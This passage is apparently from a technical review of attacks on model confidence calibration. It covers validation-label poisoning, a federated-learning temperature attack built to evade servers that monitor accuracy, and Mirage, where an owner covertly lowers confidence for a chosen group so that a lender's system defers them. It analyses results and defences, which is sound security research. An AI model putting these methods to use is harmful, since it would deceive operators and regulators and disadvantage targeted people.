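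Independently relabelling a sample of the training rows would probably catch an attack of this size. When Khan and Misri had an independent language model label the test items, its labels differed from the existing ones on 3.5% of items. If the training rows are similar, flipping 10% of their labels at random would raise that rate to about 13%, or about 26 mismatches in a sample of 200 rows instead of 7. This check would miss deletions, which leave no false labels behind, and might miss flips confined to a small group.

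### Validation labels from the same poisoned pool

Operators often split one labelled pool into training and validation data, so poison in the pool ends up in both. The table extends the earlier example of a two-class model that is right 95% of the time, where an attacker flips 10% of the calibration labels. It assumes that training is ideal and that recalibration sets confidence to the accuracy measured on the validation labels.

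| Training labels | Validation labels | Confidence before recalibration | Measured accuracy | Confidence after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flipped | Clean | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clean | Flipped | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Flipped | Flipped | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the model's confidence is 0.86 and its predictions match 86% of the validation labels, some of which were flipped. The model therefore looks perfectly calibrated, although it is right on 95% of clean labels, and recalibrating on the flipped validation set keeps the distortion. After recalibration, the confidence depends only on the validation labels, so an attacker can get the full effect by poisoning those alone. Poisoning only the training labels has no effect if the operator recalibrates on clean data.

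Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), tested the case in the third row on medical images. Penso trained networks on clean labels, replaced 20% of the validation labels at random, and then applied temperature scaling, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. The table gives Penso's results for ResNet-50 networks. The last column shows how far the flips lower measured accuracy, as calculated from the $K$-class formula.

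| Images | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE, scaled on clean labels | ECE, scaled on flipped labels | Calculated fall in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 15 classes | 65.8% | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 91.1% | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | 86.0% | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.168 |

Scaling on flipped labels left every network worse calibrated than no scaling. Because the flips lowered measured accuracy, the procedure chose too high a temperature. ECE rose almost tenfold for skin lesions but hardly changed for colon tissue, probably because the colon network went from overconfident to underconfident by a similar amount, as Laya did.

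Penso also flipped labels in both the training and validation sets, and trained with a method designed to resist label noise. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was at most 1.4 points lower than with clean labels. Scaling on the flipped validation labels raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.125 for colon tissue and from 0.035 to 0.123 for skin lesions, although the skin-lesion result varied widely between runs. On two versions of the chest X-ray data, scaling lowered ECE because those networks were badly miscalibrated to begin with. The validation set is the better target for an attacker, since Penso concludes that recalibration is much more sensitive to label noise than training is.

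Flipped validation labels also interfere with setting a threshold. An operator can normally cancel a distortion that preserves the confidence ranking by choosing a new threshold from labelled data. But if 10% of those labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model appears to have a 10% error rate at every threshold. An operator who wants an error rate of at most 5% will find no acceptable threshold and defer everything. Choosing the threshold to give a fixed coverage still works, because it uses no labels.

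Flips leave a visible sign because they lower measured accuracy as well as measured calibration. In the ideal example, the operator sees 86% accuracy instead of 95%, which could raise suspicion if they know what to expect. Deleting errors raises measured accuracy instead, and few people investigate a model for being more accurate than expected. Suppose the attacker deletes 80 of the 100 errors from a validation set of 1,000 inputs, like the one in the worked example. The remaining 920 inputs contain 20 errors, an error rate of 2.2%. An operator with a 5% limit would let the system answer everything, and its real error rate would be 10%.

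### Correcting for flipped labels

Penso's remedy is to reverse the formula. If $\tilde{A}$ is the accuracy measured in a confidence bin and $r$ the flip rate, the estimated true accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\tilde{A} - r/(K-1)}{1 - r - r/(K-1)}$$

He then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to these corrected accuracies. The method needs only the average number of wrong labels in each bin, not which labels are wrong. With the true flip rate, it reduced ECE for the three ResNet-50 networks to between 0.013 and 0.025, close to the results with clean labels.

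An operator under attack would have to estimate the flip rate, and Penso's estimates were poor on the full chest X-ray dataset, where most images belong to one class. With 5% of labels flipped, the corrected method gave a worse ECE (0.129) than ordinary temperature scaling on the same labels (0.057). The method also assumes that, for a given true label, the flips are unrelated to the model's predictions. An attacker can break that assumption by flipping labels mainly where a clean model is most confident, or only for a chosen group.

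### Attacks that choose the data

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because the affected rows aren't chosen to change confidence as much as possible. No published attack seems to optimise training data alone to distort calibration while preserving predicted labels, though research on deleting examples or on poisoning Bayesian models may contain something close. The attacks by Obadinma and colleagues are optimised for this goal, but they alter inputs after training.

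Two studies of stronger attackers mention the data-only version but don't test it. Lee and colleagues, whose attackers control training on their own devices, propose as future work choosing data or labels whose effect on the model's updates imitates their attack. Their only relabelling test, which shifted labels by a fixed number of classes, was much cruder. It produced updates very different from honest ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 or less (1 would mean the same direction). We can infer little from this about random flips at a low rate.

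Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, introduce Mirage, in which a model's owner changes the loss to lower confidence for a chosen group. They note that flipping labels or adding noise to the inputs might have a similar effect, but expect this to be harder to tune and think it could reduce accuracy. The sampling argument supports them. Lowering a group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 requires flipping 39% of its labels, and learning the majority label then takes about 20 times as many examples, which a small group may not have.

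An optimised attack could still do better than random flips. The attacker could flip labels only where the model is confident enough that its predictions wouldn't change, and leave alone inputs near the boundary, where a few wrong labels would change the prediction. In the worked example, flipping just over one in six labels among the 800 safe inputs, or about 134, would push the model's confidence on them below the threshold of 0.8 without affecting the 200 doubtful ones. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a real network would keep the two groups separate or also become less confident on similar inputs.

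## Federated learning clients that train at the wrong temperature

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a few of the participating devices, called clients. Each client trains the model for several steps on its own data, such as a hospital's patient records, and sends back the changed weights. The server averages these using a standard rule called FedAvg, counting clients with more data more heavily, and starts another round with other clients. The server has no access to the data or the training, so it can't check that a client used the assigned loss.

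In Lee and colleagues' Temperature Scaling Attack, a malicious client doesn't change its data or labels but divides the model's logits by a temperature $\tau$ before computing the loss. The client also multiplies its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by $\tau$. After training, the operator uses the model at the ordinary temperature of 1.

### From training temperature to confidence

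Take the ideal model of the previous section, which learns exactly how often each label occurs. If label $k$ has frequency $q_k$ for some kind of input, the attacker's loss is lowest when $\text{softmax}(z/\tau)$ equals those frequencies. The logits must then be $z_k = \tau \ln q_k$ plus a constant, and at temperature 1 the model gives

$$p_k = \frac{q_k^{\tau}}{\sum_j q_j^{\tau}}$$

Suppose the likelier of two classes has a true probability of 0.8. An honest client fits this with a logit gap of 1.39. An attacker training at $\tau = 2$ needs a gap of 2.77, which gives a confidence of 0.94 when the model is used at the normal temperature of 1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the gap is half the honest client's, and the confidence is 0.67. The predicted label stays the same because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps their order.

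Training at a high temperature raises a model's confidence, even though applying a high temperature after training lowers it. During training, the network learns larger logits to offset their division by the temperature, and these logits stay large when the division stops.

### Why the attacker also changes the learning rate

For one training example, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

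$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_{k,\tau} - y_k\right)$$

where $p_{k,\tau}$ is the probability at temperature $\tau$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class. Because of the factor $1/\tau$, an attacker who kept the normal learning rate $\beta$ would tend to take steps that were too small at high temperatures and too large at low ones. Using a learning rate of $\beta\tau$ cancels that factor and leaves a step proportional to $\beta(p_{k,\tau} - y_k)$. An honest client's step has the same form, with the probability at temperature 1.

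On any single example, an honest client and an attacker both push the logit of the given label up and the others down, but with different strengths. If the model already gives the label a probability of 0.8, the honest client pushes with strength 0.2. At $\tau = 5$ with two classes, the attacker's loss uses a probability of 0.57, so the attacker pushes with strength 0.43. At $\tau = 0.2$, the attacker barely pushes. An attacker using a high temperature therefore keeps training the model on examples it has nearly finished learning, which makes the model overconfident.

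Honest clients counteract this. In the two-class ideal case, with attackers making up a share $a$ of the training and every client holding the same data, the logit gap $z$ settles where the pushes balance:

$$(1-a)\,\sigma(z) + a\,\sigma(z/\tau) = q$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the two-class softmax. For a true probability $q$ of 0.8, this gives the following confidences.

| Training temperature $\tau$ | Only attackers | A quarter of clients are attackers |
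|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Low training temperatures also have legitimate uses, so an unusual temperature is poor evidence of malice. *Improving Local Training in Federated Learning via Temperature Scaling* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from partly the same group, recommends them for speeding up training when clients hold very different data. In its experiments, every client used the same temperature and the learning rate stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 37.6% at a temperature of 4 to 44.7% at 0.05, compared with 41.3% at 1. Temperature alone can therefore change accuracy noticeably, which an attacker wants to avoid. A federation that trains at 0.05 should use the same temperature at inference or recalibrate. Otherwise, by the formula above, a true probability of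 0.8 would become a confidence of 0.52.

### What the convergence theorem shows

Lee and colleagues support the coupled learning rate with a theorem about the average squared gradient of the overall training loss $F$. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled. Over $R$ rounds, they bound it by

$$\frac{2\left(F(\theta_0) - F^*\right)}{\beta E R} + \frac{\beta L \sigma^2}{M} + \beta^2 L^2 E^2 \Gamma^2$$

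where $F(\theta_0)$ is the starting loss, $F^*$ the lowest possible loss, $E$ the number of training steps per client in a round, and $M$ the number of clients in a round. $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, $\sigma^2$ limits the noise from training on random examples, and $\Gamma^2$ limits how much the clients' gradients differ. The temperature doesn't appear, so the bound is the same as for honest training.

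The proof removes the temperature by treating the attacker's gradient as approximately $1/\tau$ times the honest one. If that were exactly true, the attacker's update would be identical to an honest client's and the attack would do nothing. The approximation leaves out the difference that changes the model's confidence. Lee, Zhang and colleagues themselves note that temperature and learning rate are not interchangeable, because temperature also changes the relative weight of individual gradients and their direction.

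The two-class example shows that the bound needs an extra term for the bias that attackers introduce. All clients in the example hold the same data, so with small steps and many rounds the bound implies that the honest gradient shrinks to zero. With a quarter of clients attacking at $\tau = 5$, it instead settles at about 0.07, because the honest clients' updates would still lower the confidence from 0.87 to 0.80. The theorem makes it plausible that the attacker's steps have a stable size, but measurements are needed to tell whether they resemble honest clients' steps.

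### How closely the updates match

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues compared the change in weights after ten local steps at the wrong temperature with the change that honest training would have produced. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.96 at $\tau = 5$, 0.99 at $\tau = 2$ and 0.90 at $\tau = 0.2$. (Their text puts the minimum at about 0.93, but their chart shows 0.90.) Adding random noise to the update gave a similarity of at most 0.04, and shifting all labels by a fixed number of classes gave 0.05 to 0.31. When the attacker changed the temperature without adjusting the learning rate, the similarity fell as the steps accumulated, especially at $\tau = 0.2$.

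A real server couldn't make this comparison, because it never receives the update the malicious client would have sent if honest. It can only compare clients' updates with each other, and honest clients with different data also send different updates. The similarity between honest clients' updates is the more useful baseline, and it may well be below 0.90.

They also compared finished models. Five clean CIFAR-10 models that differed only in random seed had logits with cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.87. Their internal features scored 0.81 to 0.83 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks represent the same inputs in similar ways. The attacked models scored roughly as high or higher, so by these measures an attack changed the model no more than a new seed would.

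However, both measures ignore scale. Multiplying every logit by five changes confidence greatly but leaves the cosine similarity with the original logits at exactly 1. Multiplying all the features by a common factor likewise leaves CKA unchanged. A detector built on these measures misses the main change this attack makes, so its failure is weak evidence that detectors based on logit size or average confidence would also fail.

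### Results on three image datasets

The main experiments had 50 clients, 13 of them malicious. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked five clients at random, and each of them took five training steps. Classes were distributed moderately unevenly across clients. Lee and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows some of these results in percent. Mean confidence is calculated as accuracy minus signed ECE.

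| Dataset | $\tau$ | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 91.41 | 86.2 | 5.23 | +5.22 |
| | 1 | 91.57 | 88.5 | 3.11 | +3.06 |
| | 2 | 91.46 | 92.0 | 0.85 | −0.56 |
| | 5 | 91.09 | 96.1 | 5.02 | −5.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 68.40 | 61.8 | 6.68 | +6.64 |
| | 1 | 68.55 | 69.4 | 1.56 | −0.84 |
| | 2 | 68.63 | 74.6 | 6.01 | −6.00 |
| | 5 | 67.63 | 81.1 | 13.46 | −13.43 |
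| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 35.63 | 43.6 | 7.93 | −7.93 |
| | 1 | 36.24 | 51.8 | 15.59 | −15.59 |
| | 2 | 37.20 | 61.4 | 24.22 | −24.22 |
| | 5 | 37.57 | 75.8 | 38.19 | −38.18 |

At $\tau = 5$, the CIFAR-100 model classifies 37.57% of images correctly, slightly more than the clean model, but its mean confidence is 76%. ECE rises from 15.59% to 38.19%. Across all three datasets and every temperature from 0.2 to 5, average accuracy changes by less than 1.6 points.

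The attack reliably moves confidence in the chosen direction, but the resulting calibration error depends on the clean model's calibration. The clean MNIST model was underconfident, so an attack at $\tau = 2$ improved its calibration. The clean CIFAR-100 model was very overconfident, and attacks at low temperatures cut its ECE by a quarter to a half. Very low temperatures also had unpredictable effects on CIFAR-100. At $\tau = 0.2$, signed ECE averaged −2.9 points with a standard deviation of 13.9 across seeds, and one run ended up underconfident by 22.3 points. An attacker who can't measure the clean model's calibration might improve it by accident.

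Lee and colleagues argue that the attack would escape a server that monitors accuracy or loss on held-out data. As evidence, they plot accuracy over the training rounds, and the curves for different temperatures nearly coincide. But their results suggest that monitoring loss would work better than monitoring accuracy. Raising the temperature from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 5$ increased the cross-entropy loss on test data from 2.71 to 4.15 on CIFAR-100, from 0.89 to 1.12 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.29 to 0.43 on MNIST. Low temperatures barely changed the loss, so the underconfidence version of the attack is harder to detect than the overconfidence version.

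### How many attackers, and how extreme a temperature

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed nearly flat as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%. Signed ECE already differed from the clean value at 10%, and at 40% it deviated by about 18 to 19 points in either direction. The two-class balance equation also predicts that the deviation grows steadily. For a true probability of 0.8 and $\tau = 5$, it gives confidences of 0.82, 0.87 and 0.92 when attackers make up 10%, 25% and 40% of the clients.

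The direction of the effect stayed the same as the clients' data ranged from almost identical to very uneven, and as the honest learning rate varied between 0.01 and 0.1. Both factors also affected the clean model's accuracy and calibration, so the final errors differed.

Lee and colleagues tried temperatures from 1/50 to 50 on CIFAR-10, always with the coupled learning rate. Signed ECE kept falling as temperature rose, but accuracy dropped noticeably above a temperature of about 10. They attribute the drop to weaker gradients. That explanation seems incomplete, because the coupled learning rate compensates for the weakening at the logits. At a very high temperature, $p_{k,\tau}$ is close to $1/K$ for every example, so the attacker's training gives nearly equal weight to examples the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Training then no longer concentrates on the mistakes, which would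 also reduce accuracy.

### Heartbeats, road scenes and text

Lee and colleagues tested how the shift would affect a system with a fixed threshold. They trained a network to classify heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a standard collection of heart recordings. The system sends any prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a clinician. They counted correct predictions sent for review (needless checks) and wrong predictions not sent for review (missed checks).

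| Attack | Count | Clean model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence, $\tau = 0.2$ | Needless checks | 1,647 | 8,465 |
| Overconfidence, $\tau = 5$ | Missed checks | 250 | 1,812 |

The abstract's claim of a 7.2-fold increase in "missed critical cases" comes from the second row. That count includes all wrong predictions, even healthy heartbeats labelled as abnormal, so the increase in dangerous misses could be larger or smaller than 7.2-fold.

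It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from confidence alone, because the paper gives no accuracy for this model. If the attack changed no labels, the clean model must also have made at least 1,812 errors and sent at least 1,562 of them for review. Otherwise, some of the missed checks are new mistakes. The paper also gives the number of clients as 10 in the text but 20 in the list of settings. Both rows apply to an operator who keeps the threshold at 0.9. In the two-class ideal case, the attack preserves the ranking of inputs, so a new threshold would undo its effect on deferral.

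The driving test used DETR, an object detector that makes 100 candidate detections per image and gives each a probability of containing no object. A candidate counts as a detection if this probability is below the test's threshold of 0.3. After training at $\tau = 0.2$, the detector reported far too many objects, and after training at $\tau = 5$ it reported almost none. The excess at $\tau = 0.2$ fits the derivation, since flattening the probabilities pulls many "no object" scores below 0.3. The lack of detections at $\tau = 5$ fits less well, because if an object class clearly leads for a candidate, sharpening should lower its "no object" score further and it should still count as a detection. The attack may therefore have changed what the detector recognises as well as its confidence.

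For language models, the evidence is a single passage generated by GPT-2 after fine-tuning at $\tau = 0.5$. The text repeats itself, drifts from the facts and contains stray symbols, as one would expect from a flatter distribution over next words, which makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen. But a reader would notice the damage immediately, so the sample is weak evidence that the attack can go unnoticed in a text generator.

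### Defences during training

Robust aggregation replaces the server's plain average with a rule meant to limit the influence of malicious clients. Lee and colleagues tested three such rules:

- FLTrust computes its own update from a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other too closely over time, on the theory that they are working together.
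- MultiKrum keeps only the updates that lie closest to their neighbours.

Of the three defenses, FLTrust kept accuracy highest and reduced the overconfidence caused by high temperatures, but the model stayed strongly underconfident when attackers used low temperatures. FoolsGold and MultiKrum lowered accuracy to below about 50%, and signed ECE still changed with the attackers' temperature.

All three rules assess an update by its direction or its distance from others, so they have little basis for detecting an attack whose updates closely match honest ones. The poor accuracy of FoolsGold and MultiKrum makes their results hard to interpret, because an operator would probably have abandoned both rules anyway. Chance also matters with only five clients per round. If 13 of 50 clients are malicious, they form a majority of the five in about one round in ten, and a rule like MultiKrum, which favors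 the majority's updates, can't be expected to work in those rounds.

*FLTrust* (2020), which introduced the first of these rules, reports success against a "Scaling attack", but that attack is unrelated to temperature. The attack's success rate measures planted misclassifications, so the result doesn't show whether the rule protects against miscalibration.

### Recalibration after training

The operator can also try to correct confidence afterwards. Lee and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to attacked models, using between 10 and 500 held-out examples. Temperature scaling helped most but didn't consistently restore the clean model's calibration. The other three were isotonic regression, histogram binning and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. They improved calibration only slightly as the number of examples grew, and in several cases they made the signed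 error larger.

Temperature scaling should help because the attack is itself a change of temperature. If every client trained at $\tau = 5$, dividing the finished model's logits by 5 would undo the distortion in the ideal case. When only some clients attack, no single temperature corrects every input, so the fitted one is a compromise. For example, if a quarter of the clients attack at $\tau = 5$, the balance equation gives a correcting temperature of about 1.4 for an input with a true probability of 0.8, and about 2.4 for one with a true probability of 0.95.

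The failure of histogram binning is harder to explain. This method replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, so mean confidence equals accuracy on the calibration examples. If 500 examples were representative and the model were 68% accurate, sampling error would typically leave a signed error of only about 2 points on new data. A much larger error would suggest that the calibration examples were unrepresentative, or that the method was fitted to each class separately and the adjusted scores no longer matched overall accuracy. Either problem could also affect an unattacked model, so these results are only weak evidence against recalibration in general.

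*FedCal* (2024), which proposes a method for calibrating federated models, describes the usual way to fit a temperature as minimising the cross-entropy loss on a validation set. A federation may have no central set of labelled data to use for this. In *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025), clients fit the correction on their own data and the server averages the results. The paper finds that vector and matrix scaling, which unlike temperature scaling add a separate offset for each class, reduce accuracy more as the clients' data become more uneven. A version of vector scaling constrained to preserve the order of the classes avoids this.

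Spreading recalibration across clients gives attackers a second opportunity to distort the model's confidence. For example, the server might average the temperatures that clients report. If three-quarters of the clients honestly report 1.4 and the rest report 10, the average is 3.55, which makes the model badly underconfident without changing any predicted labels. The server could limit this by taking the median instead, as long as most clients are honest.

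### Equal accuracy without proof of equal labels

The attacks by Obadinma and colleagues preserve every predicted label, whereas Lee and colleagues show only that average accuracy barely changes. The difference matters most for Lee and colleagues' less accurate models. Their clean and attacked CIFAR-100 models classify 36.24% and 37.57% of images correctly, but these could be entirely different images, so in principle the models could predict different labels for every image. On MNIST, the error rates are about 8% and 9%, so the labels can differ on at most roughly 17% of images.

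Real models would agree far more often than in the worst case, and their similar logits suggest that the attack may change no more labels than a new random seed does. Counting the labels that differ between an attacked model and a clean one, and comparing that with the count for two clean models, would settle this.

The low accuracy also makes it unclear whether the results would carry over to models that people would deploy. Each client trains for only five steps per round, so the final CIFAR models had little training. The repeated CIFAR-10 runs by Bhojanapalli and colleagues reached about 91.7% without federated training, compared with 68.55% here. More accurate models also leave less room for overconfidence, since one that is right 92% of the time can't be overconfident by 13 points on average. An attacker might therefore achieve more against them with low temperatures. No independent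 replication seems to have appeared since the preprint of February 2026.

The attacker must also control the training software on the compromised devices, which on phones may mean breaking the manufacturer's protections or bypassing software integrity checks. A hospital or company that runs its own training as a member of a federation could easily change two settings.

Lee and colleagues suggest future work on a version of the attack that distorts confidence only for chosen classes. Such an attack could change how inputs rank by confidence, so the operator could no longer undo it by moving a single threshold. In the arrhythmia example, clients could raise confidence only when the model predicts a normal heartbeat. Missed arrhythmias would then skip review, while other uncertain predictions would still reach a clinician.

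## A model owner who lowers confidence for chosen people

A company that trains its own model can lower the model's confidence for particular people, because it controls the data, the loss and the threshold, whereas a malicious federated client shifts confidence for everyone who uses the shared model. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but would face a discrimination case if it refused them openly. The lender instead trains its model to give low confidence for these applicants, so the system abstains on them. It then puts them through a complicated review or sets demanding extra requirements, and many give up. Regulators see few outright refusals. No single threshold can fix this, because the model's confidence is now lower for these applicants than for inputs that are harder to classify.

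The lending case is hypothetical, and the paper documents no company doing this. A lender could get the same result more easily by overruling the model or reporting false scores. Tampering with the model makes sense only if someone can check that the scores come from it.

A regulator could compare how often the system defers decisions about each group without seeing the model. The lender would reply that the group is harder to predict, which may be true. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work on how abstention can harm underrepresented groups even without tampering. The dispute then depends on calibration, specifically whether the model is right about the group more often than its confidence implies.

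### A loss with two parts

The owner first trains an ordinary model and corrects its confidence with temperature scaling. They then train it further with Mirage, which uses a different loss for the chosen group. Outside the group, the loss is still cross-entropy. Inside it, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities $p$ and a target distribution $t$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{t_k}$$

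This is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For an example whose true label is $y$, the target is

$$t_k = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{if } k = y \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The owner chooses $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the target puts all its probability on the true label, and at 0 it treats every class alike. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the true class gets 0.6 and the other class 0.4, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would defer everyone in the group. (Elsewhere in the paper, Rabanser and colleagues describe the group's confidences as varying around $1/K + \varepsilon$, which would be 0.7 here, but the formula gives 0.6.)

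The owner can define the group by a rule, such as an age limit, or by collecting examples of it. They can also make the low confidence look more natural by spreading the remaining probability only over plausible classes. An age-estimation model, for instance, could divide its probability among neighbouring age bands. An appendix describes a variant with unequal weights for the wrong classes, but its formula gives the true class a probability of only $\varepsilon$. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that variant would train the model to predict the wrong label for every member of the group.

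Rabanser and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a number along with a variance. The owner trains the model to predict a larger variance inside the chosen region. In a test on synthetic data, the attacked model's uncertainty band widened only over the chosen interval.

### Why the predicted labels survive

Take again the ideal model that learns label frequencies exactly, and let $q_k$ be the frequency of label $k$ for some kind of input in the group. Averaging the KL loss over those labels and minimising it gives

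$$p_k = \frac{r^{q_k}}{\sum_j r^{q_j}}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{\varepsilon K}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Since $r$ is greater than 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the most frequent label still gets the highest probability. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $r$ is 1.5. An input whose more likely label has a true probability of 0.95 gets a confidence of 0.59, and one with a true probability of 0.70 gets 0.54. The attack moves all of the group's confidences into the range from 0.5 to 0.6 but preserves their order.

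Mirage should preserve accuracy better than flipping labels, because flipping makes the majority label much harder to learn from a small group. Mirage leaves the labels alone, so the ideal model needs no more examples than before. But a real network has less room for error under Mirage. At a true probability of 0.95, honest training separates the two logits by 2.94 and Mirage by only 0.36, so a small fitting error could change the predicted label.

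The formula also shows why $\varepsilon$ must be above zero. At zero, $r$ equals 1 and the loss carries no information about the label. When Rabanser and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the group fell to roughly chance on every dataset, which anyone checking the group's accuracy would notice. On one task with 20 classes, it dropped from 92% to 6%.

### Building the shift into a finished network

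Mirage finds suitable weights through training, but Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner could write the shift into a finished network by hand. Their lemma concerns a box-shaped region, such as applicants aged 25 to 35 with credit scores between 500 and 600. For each feature with bounds, the owner adds a few neurons that produce a positive signal only when the feature lies between them. Further neurons carry the signal to the output layer, where it adds a fixed amount to each class's logit. The signal is zero outside the box, so the model's outputs stay the same there.

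The added amounts can't be negative, so the owner lowers confidence by raising the logits of the rival classes. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94. Adding 2.54 to the rival's logit cuts the gap to 0.40 and the confidence to 0.60. But the same addition would flip the label of anyone in the box with a clean confidence of 0.80, whose gap is only 1.39. The lemma therefore proves that an owner can move scores in one region, but not that the labels there stay the same. Finer control takes more neurons, and Rabanser and colleagues call the construction cumbersome in practice.

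Taken literally, the lemma also can't be true, because such a network's output is continuous and can't jump at the edge of a box. The owner needs a transition band around the region, which they can make as thin as they like.

The construction matters for auditing because the altered network is valid. If an auditor asks for proof that the network computed a confidence of 0.60, the owner can honestly provide it.

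### Results on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on a synthetic dataset, two image datasets and two tables of personal records. For CIFAR-100, they trained the model to recognise 20 broad classes and targeted one kind of tree.

| Data | Task | Targeted group | Share of inputs | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Three classes of synthetic points | A rectangle inside one class | 5.31% | 0.15 | 97.62%, 97.58% | 0.033, 0.091 |
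| CIFAR-100 | 20 broad image classes | Willows | 1.00% | 0.15 | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 |
| UTKFace | Age in 12 bands | White men | 22.92% | 0.15 | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Credit | Whether a borrower repays | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home improvement loan | 2.16% | 0.20 | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional specialty jobs | 8.39% | 0.10 | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 |

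Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points everywhere, and accuracy within the targeted group by less than 0.2 points. The paper doesn't report how many predicted labels stayed the same, so some may have changed in ways that cancel out in the accuracy figures. Charts for eight other groups, including women, Asian people and applicants for loans above $20,000, show the same pattern.

A dishonest owner could most easily justify the lowered confidence on the Adult dataset. The clean model classifies 76% of the targeted group correctly, compared with 85% of people overall, so an honest system would also defer decisions about this group more often. Lowering the model's confidence for this group to about 0.55 exaggerates a real difference in accuracy. The owner would not have this excuse for willows, because the clean model was slightly more accurate on them than on most images.

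A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the attack milder. On UTKFace, the overlap between the confidence scores of the group and of everyone else grew from 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ to 0.91 at $\varepsilon = 0.8$, while ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.083. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an owner must choose between an effective attack and a hidden one. That holds if the owner wants to separate the group from all other inputs, but an owner who only wants the group deferred can set its confidence just below the deferral threshold. With two classes and a threshold of 0.8, $\varepsilon = 0.58$ gives a confidence of 0.79. If the model is 94% accurate on the group, its confidence would then be 15 points too low instead of 34.

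### More calibration error than the group can cause

The reported 0.116 rise in ECE for CIFAR-100 is hard to reconcile with the size of the targeted group. ECE weights each error by the share of inputs it affects, so a group with 1% of the inputs should add at most 0.01.

Confidence can't fall below $1/K$, which gives a tighter ceiling. If the clean model's confidence for the group was about right, the attack can raise overall calibration error by at most roughly the group's share times the difference between its accuracy and $1/K$.

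| Data | Most the group should add to ECE | Reported rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.035 | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.009 | 0.116 |
| UTKFace | 0.122 | 0.106 |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Adult | 0.022 | 0.013 |

The figures for UTKFace and Adult are plausible, but the other three are too high. For the Gaussian data and Credit, the clean model may have been badly calibrated within the group, with errors that cancelled those of other points in the same bins. Moving the group to different bins could then expose the other points' errors. This can't explain the CIFAR-100 figure, because changing 1% of the scores while keeping the labels can move ECE by at most 0.02.

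If the figures are right, inputs outside the group must therefore have contributed. Rabanser and colleagues report in the appendices that the attacked model still looked slightly underconfident when they removed the whole group from the test data. They think inputs just outside the group probably lost some confidence too, because neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike.

Such spill-over probably explains part of the excess, but to explain all of it on CIFAR-100, it would have to extend surprisingly far beyond similar images. The most similar images are other trees, and trees of all kinds make up only 5% of the data. By the same worst-case argument, changing the scores of every tree would move ECE by at most 0.10. A general loss of calibration from the extra training doesn't explain the excess well either, because the model trained with Mirage at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ had an ECE of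 0.068, almost the same as the clean model's 0.066.

The accuracy figures for $\varepsilon = 0$ are similarly puzzling. On Adult, overall accuracy fell by 6.9 points, but the group's own losses account for only 2.1 of them. This suggests that the training can affect people outside the group, at least in that extreme setting. Rabanser repeats the main ECE figures in his thesis without discussing the excess, so its cause remains unexplained.

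If the true rise in ECE on CIFAR-100 was below 0.01, ECE over the whole test set would barely reveal the attack, and an auditor would have to look at individual confidence bins. In the bin the attack targeted, the gap between accuracy and confidence was 0.58 on CIFAR-100, 0.37 on the Gaussian data, 0.33 on UTKFace, 0.11 on Credit and 0.09 on Adult.

### An audit that keeps the model secret

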